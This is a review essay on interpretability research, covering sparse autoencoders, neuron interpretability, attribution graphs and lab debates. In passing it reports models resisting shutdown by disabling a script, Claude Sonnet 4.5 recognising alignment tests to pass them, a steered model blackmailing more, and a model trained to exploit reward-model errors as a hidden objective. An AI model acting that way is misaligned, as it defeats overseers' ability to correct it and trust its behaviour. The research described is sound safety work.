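Bricken and colleagues found that one latent in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. Their small dictionary had one latent for base64, and a larger one had three. One fired mainly on digits, another on letters, and the third on strings that turned out, when the researchers decoded them, to contain ordinary text. Many researchers still expected a big enough dictionary to list each of a network's features once. Splitting needn't be a fault, since a more detailed map also divides a country into regions, but it raises the question of where the dividing should stop.

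Feature absorption is harder to defend. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues searched Gemma 2 for latents that detect a word's first letter, which can be checked exactly. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed silent on the word "short". The sparsity penalty explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", at right angles and both of length 1. The activations for "short" are s + t. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct them with a strength of 1 each, at a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along s + t does so with a strength of √2, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the single latent, and the "starts with S" latent stops responding to "short". The network may still represent the word's first letter perfectly well, but anyone who used the "starts with S" latent as a detector would miss some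 words that its label covers.

In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary gives a canonical list of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of entries that cannot be broken down further. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some only replaced an existing latent with finer versions, but others improved the reconstruction by adding information that the smaller dictionary had missed, so small dictionaries are incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a large dictionary, and it broke many of them into parts. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size is correct and advised researchers to choose the size that suits their purpose.

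Uniqueness also fails in a more basic way, because the latents an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights, and the resulting dictionaries shared only about 30% of their latents. The training text matters too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a latent for refusing requests, found in chatbot conversations, that did not carry over when the model read ordinary web text.

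The most awkward result came from a group at the University of Bristol in January 2025, who in effect repeated the randomisation test for saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and scored the latents with a standard automated procedure, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where it fires. Latents from random and trained networks got similar scores. A latent can be easy to describe without reflecting anything learned, because even a random network represents different words differently. The group accepted that some latents in trained networks clearly reflect something learned, but objected that the average score, which had been used as evidence that autoencoders reveal what a network has learned, could not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

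### Losing to linear probes and prompts

None of this would matter much to an engineer if autoencoders did a useful job better than other methods. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing them on one such job, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe trained on all of a layer's activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of message it had not seen in training. A single autoencoder latent could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds of message. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed roughly half of that gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder failed to capture some of the relevant information. The team gave this research a lower priority afterwards.

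Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, also in 2025, tested autoencoder probes on 113 classification datasets, under conditions in which a dictionary of concepts ought to help: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. They simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods did not consistently improve the final accuracy. Two of the researchers had worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not wholly independent, but the range of datasets makes a badly chosen task an unlikely explanation.

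AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford, tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. Its simplest competitor takes the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

direction = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

For detection, the difference-of-means direction had an average area under the curve of 0.94, against 0.70 for the autoencoder latents. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The benchmark combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, compared with 0.24 for the difference of means and 0.17 for the latents. The concepts came from existing descriptions of autoencoder latents, which if anything should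 have favoured the autoencoders.

Those descriptions were part of the problem. When the AxBench team chose latents by their performance on labelled examples instead, detection rose to about 0.9. Dana Arad and colleagues later separated latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that put it into the output, and found that keeping only the second kind made steering two to three times better. Even a threefold gain would leave the AxBench average well below prompting, but much of the original failure came from the labels and the selection of latents rather than from the directions themselves.

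SAEBench, released in the same month as DeepMind's results, compares autoencoders with one another. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 and tested them with eight kinds of evaluation. Until then, designers had mostly competed to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer latents. Improvements on that measure did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, did slightly worse on the usual measure but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage increased with dictionary size. Saliency researchers had faced the same problem when their metrics ranked methods in conflicting orders.

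### Searching without knowing what for

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues responded to the negative results in 2025 by distinguishing between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones. All the main comparisons start from a concept the researcher can already name. Given labelled examples of harmful messages, a probe can be trained directly to detect them, while an autoencoder learns a matching feature only by chance. Autoencoders are for finding concepts nobody thought to name, which a probe can't do because there is nothing to label.

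Their best evidence is a method that generates hypotheses from text. Given news headlines, for example, it trains an autoencoder on numerical summaries of them, picks out the latents that predict which headlines readers click on, and has a language model describe those latents. On real datasets, it yielded about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as rival methods.

This reply explains the results from AxBench and the harmful messages well, since labels were plentiful in both. It explains the rest of Kantamneni and colleagues' study less well, since they also looked at discovery. Latents had helped them notice wrongly labelled sentences in a grammar dataset, which nobody had asked them to find, but they then found that simple methods without an autoencoder could do much the same.

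The success with headlines also depends on click rates, which exist independently of the autoencoder, so a latent that means nothing will fail to predict them. A researcher who browses a dictionary for surprising latents in a language model has no such independent measure, and the Bristol result shows that a convincing description isn't enough. Lee and colleagues report three recurrent problems with the obvious substitute, intervening on latents. Changing one latent often affects several behaviours, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several different latents may appear to control the same behaviour.

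They illustrate the last difficulty with a translation model and a neuron that seems to make its Spanish output masculine. In the data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might therefore represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would not, and no example from that data can settle which. Someone has to test it on a sentence about a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor. Researchers can get the hypothesis from a dictionary, but confirming it takes the same work as it did for the curve detectors.

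### Features that bend

Sparse autoencoders assume that a feature is a straight direction, stronger further out. In 2024, Josh Engels and colleagues found features in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that don't fit. The models place the days of the week around a circle, roughly at

(cos(2πd / 7), sin(2πd / 7))

where d runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Adding two days means turning through two sevenths of the circle, about 103 degrees, and it works for Saturday as well as for Monday. When the researchers moved a day's position on the circle, the model's answers to questions such as what comes two days after Monday changed accordingly. They proposed that a feature may have several dimensions, provided that it doesn't split into independent parts.

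In October 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Wes Gurnee described a longer curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model breaks text into lines of a fixed width, it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on this curve, which bends through several dimensions. An autoencoder covers the curve with a family of latents, each active over a range of character counts. Each latent has a clear description, but someone reading the descriptions would probably not guess that the latents represent parts of a single quantity.

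Curves may also help explain why dictionaries have no natural size, since a continuous curve can be divided into ten pieces or a hundred and neither number is more correct.

### Rival definitions side by side

By 2026, researchers were using "feature" in conflicting senses, so the same thing could count as a feature in one sense but not in another. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes two of the traditions. In one, researchers connect individual neurons to patterns in the input, and in the other, they look for directions that may span many neurons. The latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short" shows how much the definitions differ.

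| What a feature is | Who uses the definition | Is the latent a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction | Olah and colleagues | Not the feature "starts with S", because "short" has that property too |
| A property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron | Elhage and colleagues | Only if a larger network would have a neuron with the same gap |
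| An entry in a learned dictionary | Much of the work on autoencoders | Yes |
| A pattern that people can distinguish in an experiment | Some vision researchers | Yes, if people can learn which words excite it |
| A stable cause with predictable effects | Lee and colleagues | Only if changing it does the same thing wherever it is active |
| What a single neuron responds to | Neuron-level studies | No, because the latent is not part of the network |

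Several of the disputes above are partly disagreements about which of the definitions in these rows to use. Absorption is an error under the first definition but only a curiosity about what a dictionary contains under the third. The second definition has the advantage of not mentioning people or autoencoders, but checking it requires training a larger network for every doubtful case, and someone must still decide what the larger network's neuron represents.

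### The return of the single neuron

Sparse autoencoders appealed to researchers who believed that individual neurons were too hard to interpret. That belief weakened in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. They traced circuits directly through neurons and found that around a hundred were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Mueller and colleagues had already found that latents did no better than neurons on their benchmark.

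On 15 October, Nick Cammarata, the co-author of *Zoom In* who had labelled hundreds of image patches for one curve neuron, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the company Goodfire that he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that the field misread its own best evidence and that most neurons are interpretable as they stand. Goodfire had itself promoted autoencoders in *on optimism for interpretability*, which lists them among the methods that break activations into interpretable features.

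Cammarata's first example is the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts, which he now thinks detects a V shape. An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, considered a similar explanation, that the neuron detects sleekness. In that case it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but the explainer says that researchers who ran such tests found only cats and cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata says the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is the right kind of evidence, because any of these results could have contradicted the V-shape explanation. That explanation still has to account for the cat legs in the original list. A revision of 30 October, reported in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, says that the neuron does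 detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

The experiments on the whole network are stronger evidence than a single neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and by his count 99 to 100% of them became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things in the same neuron. His small versions instead had a neuron for all kinds of car, which the large versions replaced with neurons for particular kinds. He adds that in the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, where a car feature seemed to be stored in dog neurons, no later neuron recovered the car feature.

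This seriously challenges superposition as an explanation of one image network. But neurons may still not be enough to explain that network, since *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used autoencoders to find curve detectors that were not apparent from any single neuron.

For language models the evidence is thinner. A neuron in a modern model can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The same question arose with the curve neuron. Its strong activations were nearly all curves, but they made up only about half of the total.

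Newspapers preferred a comparison with 2023, when his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. This is a different and probably easier test than the earlier project's, which counted a neuron only if a short explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in its activity. *I Can See Everything*, a broadly admiring review of the essay, makes a similar point about the popular comparison of 1.7% with 90%.

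Cammarata's argument depends heavily on what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's new meanings grow out of its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats the later meanings as offshoots of the first. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. If any chain of association counts as a single meaning, hardly any neuron could fail to have one. But if Cammarata is right, meanings should appear in a particular order, which can be tested. Someone who saves copies of a network during training can check whether the neuron detects "diy" before "do it yourself", and whether new meanings usually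 grow out of old ones. New meanings unrelated to earlier ones would count against the idea. Cammarata says he has found this kind of growth wherever he has looked, but he has yet to publish a count.

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports blunter criticism from two others. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects may have a clear meaning alone but take part in something quite different when it fires with a neuron for socks.

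A companion paper by Curt Tigges and others at Goodfire, released in November, measured how many neurons a model needs. One model they tested was made up of many "experts", small blocks of neurons, only a few of which work on each word. Switching off all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, its first post on the forum LessWrong, the little-known group inneratom-ai (2026) held the loss to the same limit in 23 models. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron a second, labelling those needed for a single token of the largest model's output would take more than three days.

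Both measurements concern how many neurons matter, which is separate from whether those neurons are easy to understand. inneratom-ai has promised a separate study of the 90% claim. The design that Hase and Bansal used with students would suit that study. A judge would see a neuron's label but not its activations, and would predict which new passages activate it. The passages would have to include ones that activate the neuron weakly as well as strongly, because Cammarata and his critics disagree about the weak activations.

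## Two laboratories, two measures of progress

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic published two long papers that relied on a closely related tool. Both teams hoped to make advanced AI safer, and according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, researchers from both companies helped to replicate and extend Anthropic's new method. Yet by the end of the year, the two teams disagreed about how to tell whether interpretability is making progress.

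### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for producing an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a language model takes to get from one prompt to the next token.

A sparse autoencoder can show what a layer represents but not what the layer computes. A transcoder takes in the same activations as a layer's block of neurons and tries to predict the block's output, so it can stand in for the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, the equations are

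a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is what the layer takes in, E₃ is a table of weights, and a₃ lists the strengths of the features that read from the layer. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. D₁₃ holds the weights with which first-layer features write to the third layer, and ŷ₃ is the prediction of the block's real output, y₃. Training minimises

loss = Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

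The first sum runs over the layers and the second over the features, and dᵢ contains everything that feature i writes. The constants λ and c set the size and shape of the penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderate one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

Putting the transcoder in place of every block of neurons gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy cases.

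The replacement's output differs from the model's too often for it to take the model's place, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's, and they freeze the attention weights at the values the original model used. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, but the corrections guarantee that match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

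The corrected version is easier to analyse because its features affect one another by simple addition. The weight of an edge in the graph is the strength of the earlier feature times the strength of its connection to the later one. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1. A "Texas" feature with a strength of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1.5, a "capital" feature contributes 0.8, and an error node subtracts 0.1. The total is 2.2, so "say Austin" is active. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 0.7 and the feature would be inactive.

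Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word, because the method freezes the attention weights. On the name task, it would miss the step in which the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from "John".

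### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic product, using 30 million features. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

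In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so once the researchers had settled on their labels and groups, they tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named another state's capital. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

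They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the Dallas sentence should not have produced the capital of a state the prompt never implied.

The way the researchers intervene guarantees that certain effects on other features match the graph, so some of the tests could not have failed. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

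Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't define "satisfying", and they chose their case studies from the successes. Even in these cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They offer the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and don't claim to know how common those mechanisms are.

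Later work found that the tool can also hide steps. Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the next turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder needs a feature for each step. But a single feature that responds to "Dallas" could write "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. This reconstructs both layers equally well and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, but the graph would show Dallas leading straight to Austin. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a small logical network whose workings were known, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The direct path in the Dallas graph could be such an artefact. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because the transcoder tends to hide such steps and because the swap worked in the original model.

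Despite these limits, Lindsey and colleagues call qualitative investigations like theirs "the best judge of a method's value", just as a microscope's value depends on the discoveries people make with it. They describe interpretability as a "pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions".

### The defence of qualitative evidence

Chris Olah, the senior figure on Anthropic's team, had already argued for this way of judging research. He and Jermyn made the case in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, published in March 2024 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where the team posts its work. They warn that most researchers train in mature fields with well-understood measurements, then bring the instincts they learned there to a field that has no such measurements.

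Their first example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same averages, spreads and correlation, though a plot shows that one is a loose straight line and another a smooth curve. Olah and Jermyn complain that some interpretability papers define a number, claim that it tracks some property, and then measure the number rigorously without checking the claim. They had made a similar mistake themselves with a way of training dictionaries that looked promising on summary statistics until the team inspected the features it produced.

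They also argue that a single number helps researchers choose between a few known hypotheses but helps little when nobody knows which ones to consider. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing explanations of the sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, however precise the measurements.

"Reflections on Qualitative Research" acknowledges that people fool themselves easily with qualitative evidence. Its main safeguard is the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise that could only have come from the object under study. Robert Hooke's observation of cells through a microscope needed no significance test, and it didn't matter how many uninteresting specimens he had left out. The paper gives the weights between curve detectors as another example. Saliency maps fail this test because their striking shapes may come from the photograph instead of the network.

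Anthropic's later attribution graphs are built using a transcoder, which could add structure of its own. Autoencoders trained on random networks had already produced latents that were easy to describe, so a graph that is easy to interpret is weak evidence about the model. The Dallas example is convincing because the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of another state, and the model then gave that state's capital.

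### Calls for results

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability more broadly. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a living brain, which people can rarely explain from the smallest parts up. A model with hundreds of billions of weights may have no faithful description short enough for anyone to understand. Hendrycks had helped to develop the approach they recommended, which starts at a higher level, with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Researchers can find and change these patterns without tracing a circuit.

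Lindsey and colleagues say that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, even for fairly simple prompts. This supports part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. But the Dallas result counts against the strongest version, since a short description of one mechanism correctly predicted a new answer. Their argument is stronger against explaining a whole network than against explaining selected parts of it.

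Chris Potts criticised the field's results while supporting its aims. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote in August that he still had no interpretability success story to point to in AI safety. His example was GPT-4o, which had begun to flatter ChatGPT users extremely that spring. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis or any other mechanistic method.

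Goodfire draws the opposite lesson from the same case. OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off", and Goodfire argues that good interpretability tools would have let them trace this impression to a specific change. That may be true of future tools, but Goodfire, which develops such tools as a business, doesn't claim that any existing one would have found the cause in time.

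Potts was optimistic about the longer term for several reasons. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists continue to study despite the difficulty. Analysis of networks had already led to better ones. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used an attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Potts had also seen several unfashionable subjects, including neural networks, become central to AI.

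Access to every weight doesn't answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, however, since there may still be no short account of what the weights do together. Potts's advice doesn't depend on whether such an account exists. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working. He also urged the field to make more concrete improvements to models and to pursue goals other than safety.

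### Why DeepMind gave up on full reverse-engineering

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of others. Dictionaries still left a substantial reconstruction error that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a part, as the backup heads did on the name task, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret. Newer models write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so one step of computation explains less of what they do.

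The team also regretted how it had judged its work on autoencoders. In 2024 it had mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. An error of zero would have been meaningful, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error meant for understanding. The team thought it had learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful messages.

Its remedy is to give each project a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. If the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful AI systems, a proxy task could be to find a hidden aim that other researchers have trained into a current model. Success at a good proxy task should make the researchers more confident of reaching the larger goal. The team warns that optimising too hard for a proxy can make it worthless. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model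 writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen test and miss every careful deception.

Curiosity-driven work still has a place, but the team tries to see within about two weeks whether a line of research is working, and then looks for a task that would confirm the findings. In one project it supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the original model it came from. The two differed mainly at a few points, such as sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered. The researchers guessed that the original model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right points. They therefore had the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model to signal when it should reconsider, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

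The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown, so the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and let itself be shut down. Once the prompt said that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team didn't need to examine its activations. But the explanation may not extend to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

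### The test that Claude recognised

Google DeepMind takes its main example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested and chose the most ethical action to pass.

A small team led by Jack Lindsey looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. They obtained it from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much as AxBench's simplest method had subtracted one average from another. They then subtracted this direction while the model worked:

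new activation = old activation − strength × direction

The rate of bad behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction. DeepMind's team concludes that researchers can do something useful with a very incomplete understanding of a model.

Subtracting the direction may instead have caused misconduct that would never have occurred in real use, because the direction might contain concepts related to bad behaviour as well as to testing. The DeepMind team acknowledges this explanation but doubts it. The team also considers the alignment tests highly contrived. The 8% is therefore better treated as evidence that the original 0% was unreliable than as an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave.

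This work comes close to the success that Potts had found missing a month earlier, but it doesn't vindicate the mechanistic programme. Lindsey's team changed the model's behaviour without explaining how the model recognises a test, and the DeepMind team classes the work as using the model's internals rather than as interpretability. The work looks more like the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

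The project didn't follow DeepMind's procedure very closely either. According to DeepMind, it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often. Making the blackmail rate the target would have been a mistake, because the researchers could have raised it with a direction that simply made the model worse. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful while he is exploring. DeepMind's team accepts that this approach works for him, but attributes his success to unusually good research judgment and early access to new models.

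### Whether tasks crowd out understanding

In the online discussion of DeepMind's statement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Both arguments depend on which discoveries one counts, and Ngo's examples leave out people who followed their curiosity and found nothing.

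Studying a network's internals takes a lot of work, so a project that does this may survive only if it does better on its task than easier methods such as changing the prompt. Suppose a team spends six months on a circuit that explains why a model lies and builds a lie detector from it, but a simple probe trained in an afternoon detects lies equally well. A laboratory that funds only methods that beat the alternatives would drop the circuit, even though it might explain when both detectors will fail.

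DeepMind's statement partly answers this by allowing a very broad range of proxy tasks. For a project aimed at understanding, the task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. The experiment that produced "Sacramento" would qualify, and so would the tests of the curve detectors. However, the team also wants evidence that matters outside interpretability, and it holds work on tiny models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard because they are so unlike current models. The name circuit might not have met that standard.

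The team acknowledges that its members disagree about how much free exploration to allow, and it accepts that some of the field should continue exploring. It claims only that more researchers should move towards practical tasks than away from them. The team says that it is giving up, in a strictly technical sense, on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AI safer.

### Searching for a hidden objective

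One earlier experiment suits both views. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Other researchers, who didn't know about the objective, then had to discover what was wrong with the model.

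Three of the four teams found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data, and prompts designed to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team failed to find it. That team could prompt the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

This test has a right answer, which qualitative research usually lacks, and it leaves the teams free to follow whatever looks strange. DeepMind's team uses it as an example of a proxy task that is really about understanding. It also avoids a weakness of using the hand-found name circuit as an answer key, because the organisers put the objective in the model themselves.

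Four teams are too few to compare methods, though, and the three successful teams differed from the fourth in more than one way. DeepMind's team points out that the data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the job was an elaborate text search. A real auditor might have no such documents and wouldn't know whether there was an objective to find.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model with this kind of objective, but without blinding. They found that features for the biases of reward models were active in every conversation with a user, even where the biases had no obvious relevance. In one conversation about law schools, the model abruptly advised the user to call emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. The graphs gave a useful account of a known problem, but Lindsey and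 colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an unknown one, so an audit that found nothing would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

### The workspace paper

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much larger claim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that a small part of a model's activity holds concepts that the model can put into words, keep in mind and use in many kinds of reasoning. The paper borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a store of information that many specialised brain processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the contrast between this activity and the rest with an image that pops into a person's head while other circuits control their breathing unnoticed.

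The researchers looked for these concepts with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations h would change the activations of the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. These are the words that the activations would tend to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not it is about to say them now. Averaging matters because a pattern may promote a word in one unusual context without representing that word in general.

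In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer, and when the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of many concepts into the part that the lens can express in a few words and the remainder. The first part typically made up 6 to 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. Swapping the lens directions succeeded in 88% of trials.

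This is less surprising given that the researchers built the lens from effects on the model's words. Tests of silent reasoning provide stronger evidence. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", though the model wrote neither. In another experiment, they replaced the model's representation of Spanish with that of French while it read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and gave France's old currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The shared representation therefore affected deliberate answers without controlling the more automatic task of continuing the text.

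The model's control over these contents is imperfect. Telling it to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction did, and mentioning a concept could evoke it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have reproduced the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

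Two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory responded to early drafts. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, welcomed the parallels but said one central feature remained to be fully demonstrated. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once, a process they call ignition. They proposed gradually increasing the strength of a stimulus to see whether the workspace switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond smoothly. Anthropic later found that the model settled abruptly on one reading of ambiguous evidence. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which language models largely lack.

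### Where the laboratories stood in late 2026

In the same set of commentaries, DeepMind's Neel Nanda wrote that he was persuaded that models have a working memory for the intermediate steps of a computation, which he considered by far the paper's most interesting claim. He was also persuaded that the lens is better for reading this memory than an older, simpler tool. His team had reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He was less sure about some of the detailed properties and gave no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

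Nanda was only somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice. He wanted to try it on DeepMind's Gemini models and predicted that it would be moderately useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, but with many false alarms and missed problems. Part of its appeal was that it seemed to work well with as few as ten short prompts.

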